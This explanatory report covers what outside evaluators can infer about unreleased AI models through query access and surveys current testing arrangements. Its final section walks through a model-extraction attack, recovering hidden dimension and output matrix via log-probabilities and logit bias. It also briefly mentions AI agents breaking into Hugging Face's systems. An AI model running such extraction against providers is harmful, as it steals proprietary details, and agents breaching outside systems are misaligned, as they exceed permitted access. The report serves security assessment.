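# What evaluators can infer about unreleased AI models from query access

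## What a model's outputs can reveal and what developers keep secret

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models in private and sell access to them over the internet. Before launching a model, some developers let government bodies and independent testers query it to look for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot see its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) or its activations (the values it computes while processing an input).

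Developers worry, with reason, that a model's answers reveal more than safety results. The same fixed computation produces every answer, and evaluators can infer some of its features from measurements of the outputs, such as how wide the internal vectors are, how the model splits text, and when its training data ends. How much an evaluator can recover depends heavily on what the interface returns alongside the text.

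### From text to probabilities

A model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. A tokenizer, a fixed procedure with a set vocabulary, first splits the input into these tokens. One tokenizer might split "unhappiness" into three tokens and another into two. Vocabulary sizes also differ. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4.

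The network then condenses the whole input into one list of numbers, the hidden vector. Its length is the hidden dimension, a measure of the model's width, and in the LLaMA family it runs from 4,096 to 8,192. In the last step the model multiplies this vector by an output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row produces one raw score, a logit. Carlini and colleagues write the whole chain as softmax(W · g(p)), where p is the prompt, g(p) the hidden vector and W the output matrix. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₙ of an n-token vocabulary into probabilities:

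pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose a toy model has a three-token vocabulary and a hidden dimension of two, and the prompt "The capital of France is" produces the hidden vector (2, 1).

| Token | Row of the output matrix | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
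| Paris | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | −0.17 |
| Lyon | (1, −1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | −2.17 |
| Rome | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | −3.17 |

The log-probability in the last column is the natural logarithm of the probability, so 0 means certainty and lower numbers mean less likely tokens. Any two tokens differ by the same amount in the logit and log-probability columns. Paris, for example, is 2 higher than Lyon in both. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change any of the probabilities, so an evaluator who sees the log-probabilities can work out the logits except for a constant added to all of them.

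Some interfaces also offer a logit bias, a setting that lets the user raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. With a bias of 2 on Lyon, Lyon and Paris tie at 0.488 each. Interfaces that return log-probabilities usually return them only for the few top-ranked tokens, but a user can use logit bias to raise an obscure token into that group and then work back to its original score. In a real model, a few thousand hidden numbers determine about a hundred thousand logits, and this mismatch makes the hidden dimension measurable from outside.

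A model produces text by drawing one token according to the probabilities, appending it and repeating the process. Text alone therefore gives a noisy estimate of the distribution. A user who asked the toy question a hundred times would see "Rome" about four times, give or take two, whereas a single log-probability gives its probability to several decimal places. Reasoning models make the distribution harder to estimate because they write intermediate text before they answer, and each repeat follows a different line of reasoning.

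Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during the long training run that adjusts its weights. Customers normally see only the version the developer chose to sell, but an evaluator may receive several checkpoints before the developer makes that choice.

### What an interface returns besides text

Log-probabilities reveal more than any other extra output, and developers have restricted them the most. According to Carlini and colleagues, many interfaces offered both log-probabilities and logit bias on their best models before 2024. OpenAI let users bias up to 300 tokens at a time. The researchers showed how to extract internal details through these two features and warned the affected companies. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces.

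By November 2026, customers of flagship models usually get no log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs customers to remove the log-probability settings from any request unless reasoning effort is set to "none". The flagship GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that log-probabilities are still available from those models when it is used. Anthropic runs a layer that lets customers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software, and its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probabilities and logit bias as ignored.

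For Google, the evidence is thinner and comes from its developer forum. J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that log-probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models, and a reply described the change as intended for all 3.X models. An earlier post, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that the feature had stopped working from one day to the next on two preview models. Because the outputs available to customers may change during a model's life, an assessor should check the documentation on the day of the assessment.

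Developers still report token counts, probably because customers pay by the token. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the months before GPT-6, gives a sample usage record with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of which were used for hidden reasoning. The customer in that example saw an answer of at most 162 tokens but could tell exactly how many tokens the reasoning took. Google and SpaceXSI, the developer of the Grok models, also report the number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI also documents a way to count the tokens in any input exactly.

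Customers can measure response time themselves, without the provider's cooperation. Most interfaces can stream text as the model produces it, so a user can time the wait for the first token separately from the pace of the rest. OpenAI also reports its own processing time in a response header, which Anthropic says its replies don't include. Dividing the token count by the time gives a speed. Carlini and colleagues deliberately left timing out of their analysis, so their results don't measure how much it adds.

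Customers can read at most a summary of a model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it produces before its answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Anthropic's newer models return an empty field by default, and customers who ask for more receive a summary written by a different model. Several of those models may also refuse a request to spell out their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI and Google offer summaries on request, and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describes the same for Grok 4.7. Some providers also return the full trace in encrypted form, which customers can send back to continue a conversation but cannot read.

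There have been exceptions to this rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, show raw reasoning, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes. Anthropic returned full reasoning from Claude Sonnet 3.7, but an October 2025 version of its *Extended thinking* told customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models to contact its sales team.

Error messages can also reveal a little. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a contributor compared two refusals. One stated that the user lacked permission to request log-probabilities, and the other that reasoning models do not support them. The first wording would suggest that the feature is available to someone else. The same contributor recalled that some OpenAI models used to reject every value but 0.98 for one sampling setting, so anyone who tried a few numbers could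 find the fixed value. Such leaks reveal more about how the developer runs the service than about how it built the model.

| Output | What a flagship model's customer usually gets, late 2026 | Main inference it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Training cutoff, size (from factual knowledge), material for training a rival, rate of progress |
| Log-probabilities and logit bias | No, though some smaller models still return log-probabilities | Hidden dimension |
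| Token counts | Yes, often including hidden reasoning | Tokenizer |
| Response time | Yes, by the customer's own clock | Parameter count |
| Reasoning trace | A summary or nothing | Material for training a rival |
| Error messages | Yes | Service settings and limits |

### What developers withhold, and why

In its 2023 GPT-4 report, quoted by Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI declined to give the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. Google withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model the same year. Current product pages omit similar details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the price, the rate limits, the maximum input of 922,000 tokens and a training cutoff of 30 April 2026, but does not give the parameter count or architecture, or describe the data.

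A developer may also keep secret that an unreleased model exists, when it will launch, and how much better it is than the model now on sale. Evaluators learn some of this just from being invited to test the model.

In 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for keeping details of its models secret. Carlini and colleagues explain that models are expensive to train, so a rival who learns how one was built saves money, and that a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it.

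Developers cite both competition and safety as reasons for hiding reasoning traces. When OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took this to mean that the company did not want other models trained on its work. He was unhappy with the decision because he could no longer see how the model had handled his prompts. For the later o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* attributes the restriction to safety. Anthropic cites preventing misuse, which could refer to either concern.

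An assessor should distinguish competitive secrets from details that help an attacker, because they need different protection. A competitive secret loses value as rivals catch up, and leaking it does little harm if the person who learns it has no link to a rival. A detail that helps an attacker stays dangerous for as long as the model is in service, and it hardly matters who leaked it.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, worked out much the same extraction method as Carlini's team at about the same time, but saw the leak more favorably. The pattern in a model's log-probabilities works as a signature, which outsiders can use to check which model an interface is serving and to detect unannounced changes. The three researchers would rather providers kept the access that makes this possible. Their argument is strong for safety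 evaluators, because a test result means little if the developer then ships a different model. A developer who removes this access to hide the model's hidden dimension also takes away a legitimate way for evaluators to check that the model is the one they tested.

### Added exposure

Most of what an evaluator could infer from an unreleased model can also be inferred by customers once the developer sells access to it, so a list of everything the evaluator could infer is of little use in assessing an access agreement. After release, any customer can ask the model about recent events to date its training data, time its answers, or count its tokens. Rate limits will not restrict customers much. OpenAI's published limits allow customers on even the lowest listed tier to send GPT-6 Astra 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute.

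The better measure is added exposure, which is how much more an evaluator can learn than any customer could after release, and how much earlier. For each fact a developer wants to protect, the assessor asks how precisely and when the evaluator could establish it, then asks the same about a customer. The differences in precision and timing make up the added exposure. If no customer could ever establish the fact, the difference in timing is unlimited.

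OpenAI publishes GPT-6 Astra's training cutoff, so an evaluator who had worked it out eight weeks before launch would only have learned it eight weeks early. Astra's customers don't receive log-probabilities, however, so an evaluator who did, and who had enough control over the interface, might be able to measure the model's hidden dimension, which customers could never measure by that route. The same reasoning applies to raw reasoning traces.

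An evaluator can have an advantage over a customer through earlier access, deeper access, or access to versions that are never released. These versions include intermediate checkpoints and helpful-only versions, which lack refusal training so that evaluators can measure a model's full capability. Customers never get to query them, so anything an evaluator learns from them that does not also apply to the released model is all part of the evaluator's advantage. The same is true of what an evaluator learns from a model that the developer cancels after testing.

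The measure has two weaknesses. An assessor might use it to justify disclosing anything that will eventually become public, even though a few weeks' notice of a rival's launch may be worth more in a fast-moving industry than knowing the model's parameter count. The definition includes time for that reason. The measure also depends on a forecast, because nobody outside the company knows for certain before release what the customer interface will return. The interface of the developer's current flagship is a reasonable guide, but the Gemini episode shows that it can change quickly. An agreement that copies last year's customer features may give an evaluator more than any customer has by the time testing starts.

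The assessor first establishes which versions of the model the evaluator receives, which outputs the interface returns, how many tokens the evaluator may use, and how long before release access begins. The assessor then checks, for each inference, whether that access meets its requirements, how much the inference would cost, and how much error it would have. It makes sense to score the agreement and choose safeguards only after these checks, because restricting an output that supports no added inference hinders the evaluator without protecting any information.

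## Establishing what access a testing arrangement grants

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and the arrangements that followed differ widely. An assessor can't tell from such a phrase whether the evaluator sees log-probabilities or how many versions of the model the developer provides. The assessor therefore records the same list of details for every arrangement, using the contract where possible and otherwise what the two sides have published.

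| Item | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Interface outputs | Text, log-probabilities, logit bias, token counts, response times, and any setting that customers lack | Decides which features of the model the evaluator can measure |
| Model versions | Every checkpoint and variant, including helpful-only versions and models the developer does not plan to release | Customers never get to query most of these |
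| Reasoning traces | Raw, summarized or absent | Flagship customers get a summary at most |
| Token budget | Total tokens in and out, the rate limit, and who pays | Some inferences need a great many queries |
| Duration | First day, last day and expected release date | Shows how much earlier than customers the evaluator learns something |
| Logs | Who stores the prompts and answers, where, and for how long | Affects what the developer can detect and what the evaluator can take away |
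| Publication | What the evaluator may publish, who may redact it, and who else receives the full findings | Determines how far a fact spreads |

A description of the testing period needs its dates as well as its length, because a six-week test that starts a week before launch may reveal less than a three-day test that starts three months before launch.

Both the developer and the evaluator may keep logs. The developer could use its record of incoming queries to notice attempted extraction, such as thousands of near-identical prompts that differ only in the logit bias. The evaluator's copies of the answers are what a rival would need to train a model, and the evaluator can still have them after its access ends. Where the testing happens often determines who keeps which records. An evaluator working on the developer's machines may leave with little more than notes, whereas a government that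 runs a model in a classified facility may withhold every record from the developer.

A publication clause restricts what evaluators can publish about a model, but it does not prevent them from measuring properties such as its hidden dimension.

### Where black-box access ends

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) offer a detailed vocabulary for this record in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They distinguish between what an evaluator can do with a model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

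The paper sorts access to the model by depth, starting with black-box access. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and some ability to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the evaluator's own examples. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its activations and the gradients that show how changing each weight would change the result. The paper then combines depth, information and time into three access levels.

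| Access level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer explains | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model, its checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read raw reasoning traces; switch safety filters on and off | The standing instructions given to the model, topics left out of the training data, a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tune the model, change how it picks tokens, and see log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Also sampling settings and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods | At least 20 business days |
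| AL3 | All of AL2, plus view and change activations, see gradients and logits, and inspect the safety filters directly | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues place log-probabilities just outside black-box access. But the model returns them with its text, and they expose no weights or activations, so they also fit the plain definition of black-box access. An agreement that grants "black-box access" may or may not include them, so the assessor has to ask. Reading activations or gradients, or changing the weights through further training, goes beyond black-box access under either definition.

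The levels also separate log-probabilities (AL2) from logits (AL3), but this distinction protects little because an evaluator can work out the logits from the log-probabilities, up to a constant. Returning log-probabilities for only a few tokens protects more, so the record should also state how many tokens each reply gives log-probabilities for.

An arrangement's access level is a poor guide to how much it reveals beyond what customers can already see. The lowest level, AL1, includes raw reasoning traces, helpful-only versions and checkpoints, none of which customers of a flagship model get. Log-probabilities are one level higher, although OpenAI still returns them from some of its cheaper models. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels to describe how thoroughly an evaluator can test for dangerous capabilities, and they work for that purpose. Someone assessing confidentiality should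 instead look at the individual kinds of access the paper lists and ignore the overall level.

A list of the evaluator's access needs separate entries for information the developer provides. If the developer shares a breakdown of its training data, for example, the evaluator doesn't need to infer the training cutoff by asking the model about recent events. The assessor can exclude disclosed facts before estimating what queries could reveal.

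Charnock and colleagues also describe how a developer who can't give evaluators more weeks of access could offer log-probabilities instead. Evaluators who see the probabilities directly need fewer samples to reach the same statistical precision. This makes sense for testing, but it may also let evaluators measure the model's hidden dimension, which a longer head start alone would not. They acknowledge that risk, citing the extraction work of Carlini's team, and judge that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers because technical and legal safeguards can contain the risk.

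A second framework, which focuses on security, comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert recommend that developers, evaluators and policymakers all adopt the same black-box, grey-box and white-box vocabulary. They also provide a list of threats and an Access–Risk Matrix for identifying and assessing the risks of outside access. The threats they emphasize are theft of intellectual property, manipulation of the model, and its use as a weapon by adversaries. Inference from queries is a form of intellectual property theft in this scheme. A helpful-only version raises the risk of use as a weapon, since anyone who obtained access could put it to harmful use without learning how it works. The full paper, including the matrix, is available from RUSI with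 a free account.

The framework's principles can be used to check whether an agreement gives evaluators only the access their task requires ("least privilege"), limits the information they receive and keep to what the task requires ("data minimization"), and makes their access expire ("time-bound access"). The framework also warns developers against using security as a reason to block tests that matter for safety.

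### Government testers

Government institutes in the UK and the US test models by agreement with developers. Charnock and colleagues, citing the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model), report that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about a week or less. They also report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart several versions of the filters that screen prompts and answers, along with the filters' scores, design details and known weaknesses. Such information would help an attacker more than a rival, so it remains sensitive after launch.

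The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*, it announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (then the name of Grok's developer). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports a total of five major developers.

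NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main terms. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match new government priorities, so the original terms no longer describe the access those companies grant.

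The term that most affects added exposure may be who sees the results. Evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's tests, and a task force of national security specialists from several agencies regularly gives feedback. NIST also lists an understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of the agreements. Officials who want to know how fast American developers are progressing are therefore part of the intended audience, so an estimate of a developer's rate of progress would not be an accidental leak from this arrangement, even if the developer considers that rate a secret.

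NIST's announcement doesn't mention log-probabilities, reasoning traces, token budgets or the length of a test. A version with reduced safeguards could be a helpful-only model or the ordinary model with its external filters switched off. The difference matters because switching off external filters doesn't change the underlying model.

The European Commission's AI Office can compel access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies with the Act or to investigate a serious risk, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its requests with fines. The Commission may request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Each request must include its purpose, the reasons for it, and a deadline for providing access. An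 assessor can therefore take some entries from the request, though the Act does not set a token budget or a list of outputs.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for giving independent evaluators "appropriate" access. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, signatories must also give evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to their reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues infer that the same probably applies before release, and they match AL1 to the Code's minimum standard, though they accept that others may read the Code differently. If they are right, the Code encourages developers to give evaluators some of the outputs that they hide from customers.

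### METR and the embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside testers often worked on a model's final checkpoint shortly before launch. Evaluators with this access learn little that customers couldn't learn soon afterward. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues that such late tests could not have caught the problems behind the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It proposes placing evaluators inside the developer during training, which also gives them a longer head start over customers and more versions to query.

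Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, test internal models and read their reasoning traces for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site over three visits. There was so much material that the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. An assessor should ask whose models such agents run on, because a copy of the transcripts may end up on a rival developer's servers.

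On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said that some safety-relevant information, such as details of computing power and training, is too commercially sensitive to publish, but that evaluators could examine it on the public's behalf. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

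The last exclusion covers the architecture, which includes the hidden dimension. An evaluator with log-probabilities might recover that dimension without seeing any withheld documents. It is not known whether METR's access includes log-probabilities. When an agreement withholds a fact, the assessor should check whether the permitted outputs would reveal it.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. METR is in the third tier, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, and pays for its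 work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

The first results show how a redaction clause works in practice. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely gave their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated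 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR worked from a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, so little of what it learned there would have required inference from a model's answers.

OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies the behavior of AI models, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's general list of what the evaluators may receive, depending on the task: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with researchers.

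The terms of individual arrangements are narrower than this list. Transluce published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Starting in early December, its staff have six weeks with "a handful" of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw reasoning traces, examine selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and use some of their own tools on the models. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for the computing and supplies their work devices. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. The OpenAI foundation's safety committee receives the full findings. Transluce considers this access "not comparable" to an employee's.

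The restriction on internal-only models protects OpenAI from wider disclosure, but it doesn't change what the Transluce team can learn from a model that customers may never get to query.

Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can query intermediate checkpoints and see the results of training runs, along with rewards and any available reasoning traces. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to hide findings merely because they are unfavorable.

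The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the other two. METR can sample checkpoints and read records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards for good answers. METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment. Goodfire will analyze model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The four agreements go further than what Charnock and colleagues found in January, when no developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days and no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Apollo's four months exceed those 20 days. Goodfire's work goes beyond black-box access, but how much of the white-box list it includes is unknown.

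Critics still consider OpenAI's program too limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for these arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to expand access over time. The critics have a good case on safety grounds. The same restrictions also cut embedded evaluators off from the sources that would reveal the most about OpenAI's plans, since a conversation about next year's models could reveal more than weeks of querying this year's.

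### Time and tokens

Developers and evaluators publish testing periods more often than token budgets. METR's *Featured Research* mentions that METR accepts no payment for its work but has received tokens for it from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It doesn't give the amounts. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI covers computing costs, but the terms don't include a figure either.

An agreement that sets start and end dates but no token limit only loosely limits the number of queries, even if the period is short. OpenAI allows its lowest listed tier of GPT-6 Astra customers a million tokens a minute. At that rate, an evaluator running continuously could process 1.44 billion tokens a day, or about 10 billion in a week and 40 billion in 20 business days (four calendar weeks). Evaluators' rate limits may be lower or much higher.

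The table below lists the terms of each arrangement. "Unknown" marks a term to ask the parties about, since they may have settled it in a contract or disclosed it elsewhere. Token budgets and log storage have no columns because both are unknown for every arrangement listed.

| Arrangement | Log-probabilities | Raw reasoning traces | Model versions | Testing period | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
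| UK AISI | Unknown | Unknown | Several versions of safety filters; model versions unknown | A week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unknown |
| CAISI, five developers | Unknown | Unknown | Unreleased models, often with reduced or no safeguards; checkpoints unknown | Unknown | Unknown; evaluators from across government may take part |
| EU AI Office | May request access by technical means | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
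| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Unknown | Yes | Internal models | Unknown; report covers February–March 2026 | Companies approve non-public evidence |
| METR at Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | From October 2026; end unknown | No veto; Anthropic can redact |
| METR at OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Checkpoints from one training run | Unknown | Unknown |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unknown | Yes, where available | Intermediate checkpoints, selected unreleased models | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
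| Transluce at OpenAI | Unknown | Yes | A handful, at least one internal-only | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Models during training | Unknown | Goodfire plans to publish findings |

No arrangement in the table is confirmed to grant access to log-probabilities. Until the parties clarify whether they are included, the assessor can estimate the exposure with and without them, and pursue the question only if the two estimates would lead to different decisions.

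Access may also change during a test. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Such reports will help future assessors, but they arrive after testing ends. An assessor working under a live agreement needs to keep a record of its access, with each entry dated, and update it whenever the developer grants something new.

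## Recovering the hidden dimension from token probabilities

Access to log-probabilities matters more for recovering a model's hidden dimension, or width, than for inferring any other secret about the model. An evaluator with enough log-probabilities can recover the exact width, sometimes for a few dollars, but no published method recovers it from text alone.

### Why the outputs depend on the width

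The output matrix that turns a hidden vector into logits is the same for every prompt, so only the hidden vector changes between prompts. If that vector has two entries, the logits can vary in only two independent ways, even if the vocabulary has a hundred thousand tokens.

A toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3).

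| Token | Row of the output matrix | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

In every row, the third logit is twice the first minus the second. For token D, 2 × 0 − 5 = −5. An evaluator who sees only the logits can use tokens A and B to solve for the two multipliers, 2 and −1, and then check them on C, D and E. The multipliers work for all five tokens because the third hidden vector is twice the first minus the second.

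Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns. If the model had a hidden dimension of three, the third column would normally not be a combination of the first two, but the fourth would be a combination of the first three. The evaluator therefore collects logit vectors until every new one is a combination of those already collected. The number of independent vectors at that point is the hidden dimension. This limit on the number of independent logit vectors is known as the softmax bottleneck, the term Finlayson and colleagues use.

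The evaluator needs the log-probabilities of the same set of tokens for each prompt. Both the prompts and the tokens must outnumber the model's hidden dimensions, but the tokens can be a small part of the vocabulary. For a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions, about 5,000 prompts and 5,000 tokens would be enough. Log-probabilities work as well as logits once the evaluator subtracts each prompt's average. This removes the constant that separates the two, which could otherwise add one to the estimated number of dimensions.

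Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no logit vector is an exact combination of the others, and a literal count of independent vectors would keep rising. Researchers therefore compute singular values. The calculation finds a set of perpendicular directions, and each singular value measures how far the collected vectors extend in one of them. For the three prompts above, the singular values are about 13.0, 7.8 and 0. If the interface had returned 10.01 instead of 10 for the last logit, the third value would be about 0.002.

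The evaluator then looks for the largest ratio between neighboring values. The first value, 13.0, is 1.7 times the second, 7.8, which is nearly 4,000 times the third, 0.002. The largest drop comes after the second value, so the hidden dimension is two.

### The extractions of 2024

Carlini and colleagues first tried this on open models, whose hidden dimensions are public. On Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values rose with each query until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. Across six models, the result was exact for three and one too low for two. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a hidden dimension of 768, but the method gave 757. The researchers examined the model's hidden vectors directly and found that, at its default precision, they varied in only 757 directions. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model uses, which can be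 fewer than it has.

Evaluators can also use the same data to infer which of two common formulas a model uses to rescale its hidden vector just before the last step, because one formula leaves a small trace in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues found that trace in the outputs of two OpenAI models.

Commercial interfaces posed a harder problem because they returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, typically five, and those tokens differed from prompt to prompt. Logit bias solved this by raising chosen tokens into the top few. In the earlier toy model, with logits of 3 for Paris, 1 for Lyon and 0 for Rome, an interface that shows only the top two tokens would never show Rome. Adding a bias of 10 to Rome's logit moves it to first place, and the interface returns −0.001 for Rome and −7.001 for Paris. Rome now leads Paris by 7, and subtracting that from the bias of 10 gives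 Paris's original lead of 3.

The list has five places and the reference token (Paris in this example) takes one, so each query gives four logits. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by forcing the model to repeat one token several times in its reply. Each repetition lengthens the text the model is continuing, so each position in the reply gives logits for what is in effect a new prompt.

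With OpenAI's permission, they applied the method to five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Queries for the dimension | Cost of the dimension | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
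| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The team also chose not to extract those models' output matrices.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering the output matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage, each multiplied by an unknown square matrix. No number of queries can remove that unknown factor, because different matrices can produce the same logits. For example, the logits would stay the same if OpenAI doubled every number in a model's output matrix and halved every hidden vector, or if it rotated both. After allowing for the unknown factor, the typical error was below 0.0007. According to the paper, there is no obvious way to extend the method to deeper layers, because the calculations there are not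 linear.

Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension in February 2024, for under $1,000, and published the result. OpenAI's interface gave slightly different answers to identical queries, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware, so the researchers first had to work out which answers belonged together. In nearly 6,000 outputs, the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, since developers traditionally choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would have raised the estimate.

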